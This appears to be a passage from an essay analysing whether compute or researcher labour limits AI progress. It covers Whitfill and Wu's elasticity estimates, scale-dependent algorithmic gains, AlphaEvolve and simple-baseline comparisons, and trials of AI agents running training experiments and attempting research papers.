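Another way to learn how compute and labour combine is to see how AI companies changed their spending as prices changed. Since 2014 computing has become much cheaper and researchers more expensive, and a company's response depends on how easily it can replace one with the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used those responses to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour. They call this a first empirical estimate for leading AI companies. They estimated σ in two ways and got 2.58 with one and about zero with the other.

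### Estimating σ from prices

Whitfill and Wu assume that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and research compute for the amount of research it wants to do. With a constant-elasticity production function, this implies

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

where K is research compute, L is staff, w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. Suppose compute halves in price relative to wages. If σ is 2, the company gives each researcher four times as much compute, and compute takes a larger share of its budget. If σ is 0.5, it gives each researcher only 1.4 times as much, and compute's share falls. At a σ of 1 the shares stay the same.

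The data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. Whitfill and Wu report 27 observations, one per company per year, although the years they list add up to 25. Each company has its own constant, so the estimate depends on how companies changed over time, not on how they differ from one another. Wages come from DeepMind's accounts, from OpenAI's accounts for 2016 to 2018, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute is based on rental rates for the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for the chips' speed.

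Compute per employee rose steeply as compute got cheaper. The resulting estimate of the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

### Counting experiments instead of operations

That estimate measures compute in operations, the individual calculations chips perform. Operations may be the wrong measure if realistic experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, which instead uses the number of near-frontier experiments a company has enough compute to run. That number is the company's research compute divided by its training compute, times a factor x for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If a run at a thousandth of full size is as informative as the full run, x is 1,000.

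This version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

A hypothetical company shows how changing the unit used to measure compute can reverse the result. Over several years, its wages double, compute becomes ten times cheaper, its staff grows tenfold, and its research compute and training compute both grow 1,000-fold. If compute is measured in operations, it is now 20 times cheaper relative to wages and each researcher has 100 times as much, so σ is about 1.5. If it is measured in near-frontier experiments, each experiment now needs 1,000 times as many operations, so the company can run only as many as before and each researcher has a tenth as many. The price of an experiment has also risen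 50-fold relative to wages, so σ is about 0.6.

In both calculations, the company's spending on compute rises 100-fold and its spending on wages rises 20-fold. If an input takes up a growing share of the budget while getting cheaper, the company is substituting it for something else. If its share grows while it gets more expensive, the company can't easily do without it.

Whitfill and Wu got similar results when they changed the sample or the method, with one exception.

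| Sample or method | σ with compute counted in operations | σ with compute counted in near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes all of these checks as qualitatively similar. But one gives a σ of 0.89, which is below 1 and so implies that compute and labour are weak complements even when compute is counted in operations.

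### What the company data can support

The largest problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments by assumption. In the near-frontier version, research compute cancels against training compute, and the estimate depends only on whether staff numbers followed relative prices. They warn that this version "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed.

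The ratio of development compute to final training compute may well have changed. At the Allen Institute for AI, the chip time used for development rose from about one hour for each hour of final training to 4.6 hours with Olmo 3. If the companies made a similar shift, they could run more near-frontier experiments than the data imply.

The estimate that counts operations relies on better data, but Whitfill and Wu see a problem with it. If it described research correctly, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the result, but the result changed completely. Both estimates also use data from only four companies, over a period when wages, chip speeds and training runs all grew together. For example, if researchers became better at using large amounts of compute, that alone could have raised both their wages and the compute each of them used.

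The difference between the two estimates matters a great deal for forecasts. Whitfill and Wu's model gives the conditions under which progress could accelerate without limit if AI systems did all the research labour on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1, the usual threshold. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be above 1 after being multiplied by labour's weight in research, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation. If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off the same acceleration. A large temporary speedup is still possible if σ is slightly below 1.

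### Older estimates of what labour and compute contribute

To estimate how much compute contributes to AI research, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, collected 151 computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021. They compared each model's improvement over the typical baseline of its time with the compute it used and the quality of the team behind it. They measured team quality with a neural network trained on 49,251 machine learning papers to predict a paper's citations and the standing of its journal, mainly from its authors' records.

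In pooled data from the two vision tasks, 1% more compute went with 0.15 to 0.18% faster progress, and a 1% increase in the number or quality of researchers went with 0.28 to 0.30% faster progress. Doubling both would therefore speed up progress by 34 to 39%. This implies a λ of 0.42 to 0.47, close to the 0.39 that Erdil and colleagues found for the chess program Stockfish.

By these figures, a company that divided its money sensibly would spend 29 to 44% of its research budget on compute. In most American science, equipment accounts for less than 20% of the budget, so even in 2022 deep learning looked unusually dependent on equipment. The leading laboratories have since become more dependent on it, if salaries are now about a third of the cost of developing a model.

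Besiroglu and colleagues also estimated σ, and their estimates clustered tightly around 1. But they used an approximation that is accurate only when σ is close to 1, so they could easily have missed a value far from 1. They also counted only the compute behind each published model, which leaves out failed trials.

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) gives labour a much larger role, with an elasticity of 0.8 against 0.2 for compute. Doubling the number of researchers would therefore raise output by 74%, while doubling compute would raise it by only 15%. These figures fit the pattern that, over several decades, computing power doubled about every two years while AI papers and patents doubled about every ten. With an elasticity of 0.2, the growth in compute would double output every ten years, before counting any growth in labour.

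However, Douglas and Verstyuk took the 0.8 from American statistics, as the share of output that research and development firms pay to employees, rather than estimating it from AI results. The same method applied to the budgets of today's AI companies would give labour about a third. Their formula also assumes a σ of 1, and their data cover all American computers and computer scientists, not just those working on AI. Benchmark scores have improved much faster than the formula predicts, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years on their index. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect this is because the compute devoted to AI grew faster than computing in general.

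### Improvements that grow with scale

None of these studies can establish whether compute should be counted in operations or in near-frontier experiments. The answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small runs, which depends partly on how many improvements are scale-dependent.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, set out to explain a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, estimated by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. That is the estimate behind the common figure of threefold progress a year. They began with a small modern language model of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the gains were modest:

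- The AdamW optimizer was 1.87 times as efficient as an older, simpler one.
- Moving the normalization step, which keeps numbers inside the network in a stable range, gave a gain of the same size.
- A newer way of telling the model the order of the words gave 1.44 times.
- A newer activation function gave 1.17 times.

The gains also did not multiply. Replacing four components together raised the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33, although the separate tests predicted a factor of 3.43. Gundlach and colleagues compare the separate tests to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in a Model T. Estimates of software progress that multiply separately measured gains will therefore be too high.

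A much larger gain came from replacing the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, with the transformer, in which each word can draw directly on all the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes. To match a transformer trained with about $10^{15}$ operations, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute. To match one trained with about $3 \times 10^{16}$, it needed 26 times as much. (A later revision of the paper puts both figures slightly higher.)

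The gap grows because the transformer's loss falls faster with compute than the LSTM's. The part of the loss above a floor of 1.9 is proportional to compute to the power −0.093 for the transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer's advantage is the number of times more compute the LSTM needs to reach the same loss. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies that advantage by about 2.4.

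The other scale-dependent change corrected how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, a rule now named after their model, Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules give similar results at moderate scales but that the gap widens to nearly tenfold at larger ones.

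Extrapolated to the compute of 2025, the total efficiency gain is 21,400-fold, and the switch to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 91% of it on a logarithmic scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) compares this total with the gain from the same improvements at a constant $10^{18}$ operations, which is only 155-fold. Efficiency at that scale doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7.

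Measured software progress therefore depends on the baseline. If a laboratory discovered nothing new for several years but trained larger and larger transformers, its software would improve by about 63% a year measured against an LSTM and not at all measured against an ordinary transformer. Some of what economists credit to research effort may come from running an old discovery on more chips. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a follow-up post by Gundlach, puts algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same. If research effort triples each year, that gives an r of only 0.43.

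### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

Nobody has trained an LSTM with close to as much compute as a modern language model uses. Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and their final experiments took three days on eight chips. For their 2025 figure, they assume that the same curves hold at about a million times as much compute.

Small errors in the curves become large over that distance. The estimated total gain by 2023 is 3,360-fold in the revised version of the paper, down from 6,930-fold in the original. Making the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even when the curves still match the measured loss at $10^{16}$ operations. Changing the exponents without that restriction gives totals from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold.

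The exponents also depend on the data. Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.093 for transformers, while Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 on different text. That difference is more than twice the gap between the transformer and the LSTM, although the comparison between designs is still fair because both used the same text. LSTMs may also have better settings that nobody has found, since researchers have hardly studied them at scale. Gundlach and colleagues improved their LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9 by switching off one standard technique.

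The size of the total gain is very uncertain. It is less uncertain that a few scale-dependent changes account for most of it, because those changes made up the majority of the measured gain under every alternative tested.

Gundlach and colleagues may have missed some gains that depend on scale. They counted mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network works on each word, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two other studies that estimated gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, increasing with compute.

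### Do small runs predict large ones?

Researchers can sometimes discover an improvement in small runs even if most of its benefit comes at scale. The transformer was already 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in runs that a university group could afford, and a few small runs showed that its lead was growing, so a careful researcher with eight chips could have recognised it as the better design.

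Researchers make this kind of prediction with scaling laws. They train models of several small sizes, fit a curve to the losses and extend it. Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves explained at least 98% of the variation in loss within each design. In their experiments, the gap between AdamW and the older optimizer hardly changed with scale, nor did the gap between the modern transformer and one with the four older components. Liu and colleagues' curves for Muon and AdamW were also nearly parallel. For changes like these, a small run shows nearly the same gap as a large one.

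*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the operations and hardware used to develop each one. Half of them would have been possible even if each project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips.

Among the improvements that needed significant compute, the amount needed doubled each year. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest training runs grew 4.2-fold a year. If both rates held for five years, the compute needed for such an improvement would grow 32-fold and the largest runs about 1,300-fold. This difference is evidence against the idea that a useful trial has to be a fixed fraction of the largest run. It also suggests a bias in Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier estimate, which assumes that x, the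 gain from extrapolating, stays constant. If researchers got better at learning from small runs as compute became cheaper, and the true σ is below 1, the estimate is probably too low.

Barnett counts every improvement equally, though, and half of the improvements may account for much less than half of the gain. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, two changes contributed more than all the others combined.

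Other evidence shows that small runs can mislead researchers. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted past improvements into those that depend on large compute and those that do not, and tested them on a small model. The compute-dependent improvements either had no effect or slightly harmed the model, while the others helped at every scale. All the compute-dependent improvements they studied changed the attention mechanism.

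Sanderson and colleagues suggest that researchers start with small runs when they expect an improvement not to depend on compute. This helps only if researchers can guess before testing whether an improvement depends on compute, so following the advice requires some research taste.

Kaplan's rule is a consequential example of an error from small-scale experiments. Later studies traced the error to the small size of the models he and his colleagues used, a way of counting parameters that distorted the results for small models, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. The rule came from fitting scaling laws to small runs, so that method doesn't remove the risk of such errors.

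The direction of the error can also vary. Filtering low-quality text out of the training data helps small models, but one study that Forethought cites found that not filtering at all is best with enough compute. Even less is known about the later stages of training, where models learn to reason by practising on problems with checkable answers. Forethought thinks the benefit of this method probably depends on scale, because a model that is too small almost never succeeds and so has nothing to learn from. But nobody has published a curve relating its benefit to compute.

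More compute may also make good ideas easier to notice. Forethought points out that even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM on today's chips. If so, compute would substitute for research taste, and a laboratory whose compute stopped growing would need better judgement to find equally valuable improvements.

### The argument from past inputs

A different argument uses history to rule out a low σ. At 4.2-fold a year, the compute used in training runs grows about a hundred million-fold in 13 years, and experimental compute probably grew about as much. Proponents estimate that research labour grew a thousand- to ten thousand-fold, so compute per researcher rose tens of thousands-fold. If the two inputs could hardly replace each other and today's mix works well, research in 2012 should have been hopeless, because researchers had almost no compute by current standards.

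We can use the production function to turn this into a prediction about budgets. The table assumes that labour grew by 3.5 orders of magnitude, that salaries now take a third of research spending, and that companies have always divided their money sensibly. It shows the share that salaries should have taken 13 years ago. The last column also assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments hasn't changed.

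| σ | Salaries' share then, with compute counted in operations | Salaries' share then, with compute counted in near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002% | 99.9% |
| 0.83 | 6% | 71% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 1.2 | 74% | 12% |
| 2.58 | 99.7% | 0.4% |

Salaries almost certainly made up most of the spending in 2012. AlexNet, the image classifier that began the deep learning boom that year, was trained on two graphics cards. This history implies a σ above 1 if compute is counted in operations, in which case the argument succeeds, but a σ below 1 if compute is counted in near-frontier experiments. The growth of past inputs therefore can't settle the question, because the answer depends on how compute is counted, as it did for Whitfill and Wu.

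No view of what limits research explains all the evidence yet. People who think compute sets the pace can't claim that the elasticity of substitution between compute and research effort (σ) is well below 1 if they measure compute in operations, because laboratories in 2012 would then have had almost no reason to hire anyone. If they count near-frontier experiments instead, they need to explain why half of the improvements Barnett studied were found with very little compute, and why software progress didn't slow down when companies could run no more of those experiments than before.

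For 13 years compute became more plentiful relative to labour, and laboratories learned to use it in place of researchers' time. Automating research would instead make labour more plentiful relative to compute. The 900-fold increase in labour from Forethought's interviews would return compute per researcher to its level of about eight or nine years earlier. Researchers were useful then, but they had enough compute because their models were much smaller. People who think research effort sets the pace have to show that researchers would be as useful with the same compute per researcher and today's models.

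People who think research is limited by how much work can be done in parallel have to explain why a several-thousand-fold increase in researchers hasn't already reached that limit. Trammell answers that the technology for working together also improved, which may be true but is hard to check.

These facts are all consistent with the evolutionary view, on which the methods themselves changed. For example, automated searches for good training settings let researchers spend compute on work they used to do by hand. In the production function, this would appear as a larger weight on compute rather than a higher σ. The field also had years to adapt to more compute, whereas a laboratory that suddenly gained a great deal of AI labour would have to adapt much faster. In the short run, σ is therefore probably lower than the historical record suggests.

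### Experiments that would settle σ

Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ directly. The teams in such a trial would all try to improve the same training recipe, and their labour and compute would have to differ by a lot. With a third of the weight on labour, the production function predicts these speeds for a team with extra labour and the same compute:

| σ | Twice the labour | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
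|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.83 | 1.25 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 2.58 | 1.30 | 3.2 | 20 |

Doubling a team would not be a useful test, because no realistic study could distinguish a 20% gain from a 30% one. A hundredfold increase would make the difference between the views clear. No company could hire that many people for an experiment, but it could give some teams 100 times as much work from AI agents, as long as the agents ran on separate chips, leaving the compute for experiments unchanged.

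The trial would also need teams with ten times as much of both inputs to distinguish low substitutability from duplicated work. Ten times the labour alone would speed up research about 1.5 times whether σ is 1 and λ is 0.5 or σ is 0.5 and λ is 1.

A separate experiment could test whether research compute is better measured by total operations or by the number of near-frontier experiments. Researchers would rank a few dozen new variants using runs at 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the size of a large model, then train all of them at full size. If the smallest runs predicted the final ranking, the estimate that counts operations would be more accurate. If only the largest trial runs predicted it, counting near-frontier experiments would be better. The variants should include changes to attention and to the later stages of training, where small runs seem least reliable.

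Only a company with a very large cluster could run this experiment at the scale that matters, and it would have to use compute on many variants it expected to fail. It could use less compute by studying accidental changes in its teams' supply instead. Chip deliveries sometimes arrive late, and new data centres start up on dates that have little to do with how research is going. A company that recorded when each team's compute changed, and what the team achieved before and after, could estimate how much its researchers had been able to do without the additional compute.

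## What automated search for algorithms has shown

Automated searches for algorithms provide a more direct test of models that treat research as a search over ideas than company records can. The search program logs every proposal and its score, and a researcher can change one part of the program, such as the source of new ideas, and run the search again. Researchers can then measure how much extra trials help, how much the results depend on the quality of the proposals, and what resources it takes to score them.

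### Early searches and random baselines

In 2017 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google evolved image classifiers from very simple starting networks. Their program trained a population of networks, copied the better ones with a random change such as an extra layer, and deleted the worse ones. A later version produced AmoebaNet, the first evolved image classifier to beat hand-designed ones.

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar asked how much of this kind of success came from the search method. They picked network designs at random from the options that an elaborate published method had searched, and stopped training the poor ones early. Random search did at least as well as the elaborate method. A second version, in which all the candidates shared one set of weights and so each took very little compute to score, did better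 still. Random search probably did well because the people who drew up the options had already excluded most designs that fail, leaving designs so similar in quality that a clever way of choosing among them could add little.

AutoML-Zero (Real et al., 2020) removed most of those restrictions. Its program assembled learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations, with no ready-made layers or training rules. Almost all random programs of this kind learn nothing, and random search did much worse than evolutionary search. Evolutionary search rediscovered small neural networks trained by backpropagation, then improved them with techniques that researchers also use, such as averaging a network's weights over time. But it worked on tiny image tasks, and most of what it found had been known for decades.

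### The AlphaEvolve loop

A random change to a long program usually breaks it, whereas a language model can propose a change that makes sense. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that uses language models instead of random mutation. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the system in evolutionary terms, with the language model supplying the variation and a scoring program, which the user usually writes, acting as the fitness function.

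Before a search starts, the user writes that scoring program, marks the parts of the code that may change, and supplies a first version. The first version has to run, as Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* also specifies, but it can be crude. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It picks one earlier program from a database to serve as the parent, and several others as inspiration.
2. It writes a prompt that contains these programs and their scores, along with instructions and any background the user has added, such as equations or papers.
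3. A language model replies with an edit, which lists passages of code to find and what to put in their place. A fast model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) keeps the number of proposals high, and a slower, more capable one (Gemini 2.0 Pro) contributes occasional better ones.
4. The system applies the edit and runs the scoring program. It can start with easy tests, so that weak candidates drop out before the expensive ones.
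5. It stores the new program and its scores. The database keeps a varied set of good programs as well as the best one, so that the search doesn't settle on a single approach too early.

The proposals are far from random. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the model is asked to improve a small image classifier. It adds layers and replaces the Adam optimizer with AdamW, on the grounds that weight decay should help the classifier on new images.

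Better proposals reduce the number of trials a search needs. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used millions of proposals from small language models, and larger models didn't help it. Scoring each proposal could take at most 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals, so it can feasibly use about 100 compute-hours to score each one. A million 20-minute tests and 3,000 100-hour tests both take roughly 300,000 hours, although the hardware may differ. For about the same total, better proposals let the search take on problems where each test takes 300 times as many compute-hours.

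Novikov and colleagues applied the system to more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best existing answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method for such matrices, which dated from 1969.

The search program behind the matrix results took 15 mutations to evolve. This is a small example of serial depth, because later mutations start from code that earlier ones produced. Novikov and colleagues note that slow scoring limits how many mutations can follow one another, unless many machines share the work of scoring each candidate.

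### Is the evolution necessary?

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time and ran each version three times on two problems, matrix multiplication and the kissing number (how many equal spheres can touch a central one). Results were clearly worse when the model always received the original program instead of its earlier successes, and when the prompt left out background on the problem. On matrix multiplication, results also got worse when they used only a small language model, let it edit only one function, or stopped it from writing some of its own instructions. With the same compute budget, then, better proposals and a record of past results both improved results considerably.

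Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested the same idea against stronger baselines. AlphaEvolve isn't public, so they compared ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system, with two simple methods. For independent sampling, they had a language model write many separate programs and kept the best. For sequential sampling, they had the model write a batch of programs, then write another after seeing a random selection of those that ran, whatever their scores.

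| Task | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, $20 each | matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on 4 | matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on 6 |
| Ten programming-contest optimization problems | beat ShinkaEvolve on 8 | beat ShinkaEvolve on 8 |
| Ten machine learning competitions, 24 hours each | matched or beat AIDE, a specialised system, on 2 | matched or beat AIDE on 6 |

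Sequential sampling does not select programs by score until the end, so these results suggest that selection during the search, the most evolutionary part of the loop, adds little. Building on earlier programs still helps in some tasks, as the machine learning competitions show. The comparison is limited because Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run for each mathematical problem. They expect the result to hold at larger budgets, and cite later work in which a very simple method was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems, in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each.

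In its own tests on the kissing number in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found 593 spheres, against 438 for each of two simple methods and 402 for ShinkaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues point out that AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance. Selection may help only in a long search, but these results are not enough to tell.

Claims that one loop beats another deserve the same caution. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open system, outperformed ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets. Sequential sampling also did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on six of nine.

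### What people contribute before the search starts

If the loop matters so little, much of the performance must come from the setup. In one of the nine problems, the goal is to find the lowest possible bound on a quantity from Fourier analysis. AlphaEvolve lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions and was easier to optimize, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482 for $20 each. Restating the problem lowered the bound about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had.

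Evenson and Kislev's sugarcane model predicts this pattern because testing soon exhausts a fixed set of possibilities, and in these systems a person still had to change that set.

Hints in the prompt also affect results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square contains expert advice, such as placing larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt and in one of three with a minimal prompt.

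*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. If an estimate of the returns to trials from such a system counts only compute, it will attribute some of the contribution of this human work to the system.

Scoring was the weak point in another of Gideoni and colleagues' tests, in which the search designed scaffolds, meaning series of calls to a language model, to answer questions from a mathematics competition. Running each scaffold costs $1 to $10, so researchers usually score it on only about 100 questions. The model's answers vary from run to run, so the scaffold with the highest score is partly the luckiest one. The selected scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10% on new questions. Accuracy fell by only about 5% for the method of asking the model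 the same question several times and taking the most common answer, which also did better than every scaffold the searches had picked.

Running more trials doesn't solve the problem of noisy scores, because it also produces more lucky ones. Reducing the standard deviation of a score to half a percentage point would take more than 60 runs per question, at over 20 times the usual cost. Gideoni and colleagues suggest scoring every candidate on a small set of questions and retesting only the top 20% on a larger set, which they estimate would cost half as much as testing every candidate on the larger set.

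### Gains in Google's own systems

Google has used AlphaEvolve on the infrastructure behind its AI models, where a small gain applies to a very large amount of computing. Novikov and colleagues report four such uses, all with automatic scoring that was hard to game.

AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking machines when assigning jobs in Google's data centres. Some machines run out of memory while their processors are still free, or the reverse, and the leftover capacity is wasted. The formula recovers on average 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's fleet. The search scored formulas in a simulator using past workloads, and engineers then checked the best one on recent workloads that the search had not used. Since the formula only ranked machines that could already run the job, a bad one could waste capacity but not break anything.

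AlphaEvolve next optimized a kernel that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. It could change how the kernel split large matrices into smaller pieces, but not the arithmetic, so every candidate gave the right answer and only the speed varied. Half of the matrix shapes were used for the search and the rest for testing. The winning method made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Finding it took days of automated experiments instead of months of engineering.

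AlphaEvolve sped up by 32% the code that computes attention in a heavily used model. Human experts then confirmed that the new code was correct for all inputs. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit for one of Google's chips, although other design tools found the same improvement later in the process.

Speeding up the kernel by 23% cut training time by just 1%, so the kernel must have taken only about 5% of that time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than 5%. Threefold software progress in a year would take about 110 separate gains of 1%. A search like this one could contribute many of them, but someone would first have to find 110 components that have a good scoring rule and room for improvement.

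### Agents that run training experiments

Other systems search for better ways to train a model, which is closer to what AI researchers do. Karpathy (2026) released autoresearch, in which an AI agent experiments overnight on a small language model using a single chip. The agent edits the training code, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the score improved, discards it otherwise, and starts again. It may edit only one file, and its only score measures how well the model predicts unseen text. The fixed time limit makes trials comparable whatever the agent has changed, and allows about 12 trials an hour, or 100 a night.

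In one of Karpathy's runs, the agent made 83 trials and kept 15 changes. In a larger run on eight chips, it made 276 and kept 29. If the trials were independent draws from a fixed distribution, the Nth draw would set a record with probability 1/N, and the agent would have improved on its best score only about four times in the first run and five in the second. Noise in the scores can't explain the difference, because lucky scores would set records at the same slow rate.

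A search over separate parts fits much better. Suppose the training code had eight parts that didn't affect one another, such as the batch size, the learning-rate schedule and the number of layers, and each trial changed one of them. Each part would have its own series of records, and together they would produce about 16 records in 83 trials and 25 in 276. Eight was chosen to fit, and the two runs used different setups, so this is only suggestive. But it agrees with the model of McNerney and colleagues, in which a technology improves fastest when its parts depend little on one another.

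The five-minute limit also means the search finds whatever works best on that chip in five minutes, which may not work best in a long run. Muon, for example, could look better in a short test than in a long run because it makes fast early progress.

Anthropic has given successive models a similar task, speeding up the code that trains a small AI model, with the same kind of score. It reports that its best model made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Because the task stayed the same, this is some of the clearest evidence that the quality of the proposer matters. The 52-fold gain also suggests that the starting code had a lot of room for improvement. By comparison, AlphaEvolve sped up the Gemini kernel, which Google's engineers had already tuned, by 23%.

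Anthropic's automated alignment researchers worked on a problem closer to open research, how to train a strong model using only the supervision of a weaker one. This stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Several agents worked in parallel, and each method's score was the performance of the strong model trained with it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports that the agents outperformed human researchers in a limited comparison. The question came from real safety research, but the researchers who set it had already chosen a numerical measure of success.

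None of these results shows how progress depends on the number of agents. The closest evidence is still the comparison of one agent with four in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*.

### Open questions with no automatic score

Kirgis and colleagues tested what happens without such a number. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished NeurIPS submissions for their central research question. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables of data could detect that new data differ from what it was built for. An AI agent got the question, six days, $3,000 for running the model, chips for experiments and access to the web, and had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the result. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.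 Its advantage is that the agent can't find the answer online and the reviewers know the question well.

The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled the papers. Nine of the eleven researchers whom Kirgis and colleagues polled beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

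Both authors thought the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own. But the agents tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped them when the first results disappointed. They began with the most ambitious idea, so each hasty rejection left them with a weaker one. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and never changed direction in its remaining 110 hours. It then argued from its own failures that no such detector could exist, which one author called "a huge leap".

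Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a shortage of trials clearly did not hold the search back. They used cheap trials badly, rejecting ideas on evidence too weak to justify rejecting them. In terms of research taste, they could propose good candidates but could not tell when to trust a test.

The agents could also send drafts to another copy of the model and to several AI reviewing tools. These AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. When the tools disagreed, both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one. Across about 15 rounds, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but it usually returned a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright.

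Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if an AI reviewer could reliably judge research, developers could train agents using its verdicts and might make quick progress. But since both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Models that predict which of two published methods will perform better might also be used to judge research with little compute, but they have the weaknesses already described.

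The study is small, and some of its features probably put the agents at a disadvantage. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the question in their own way. No human researcher attempted either question in six days, so it is unclear how many would have passed. Anthropic limits what its stronger Fable 5 can do in frontier AI research, and Kirgis and colleagues could not test it. They also acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent.

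To test the objection that the software around the model was at fault, the researchers repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own coding tool. That agent did better in finding a real dataset to work with, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the one it chose. Unlike the earlier agents, which had stopped with money left, it used its whole budget, but its experiments were still too small and its paper had nothing new.

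The contrast with engineering is the most solid part of the result. In an earlier experiment, a similar setup with an older model built and released a phone app by itself. Epoch AI also finds signs of strength in engineering in practice. Contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

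### What a score costs

Automated search has succeeded most clearly where a computer can score candidates quickly and only good candidates score well. The number of candidates a search can try falls steeply as scoring takes more time or compute.

| Search | Cost of one score | Candidates tried |
|---|---|---|
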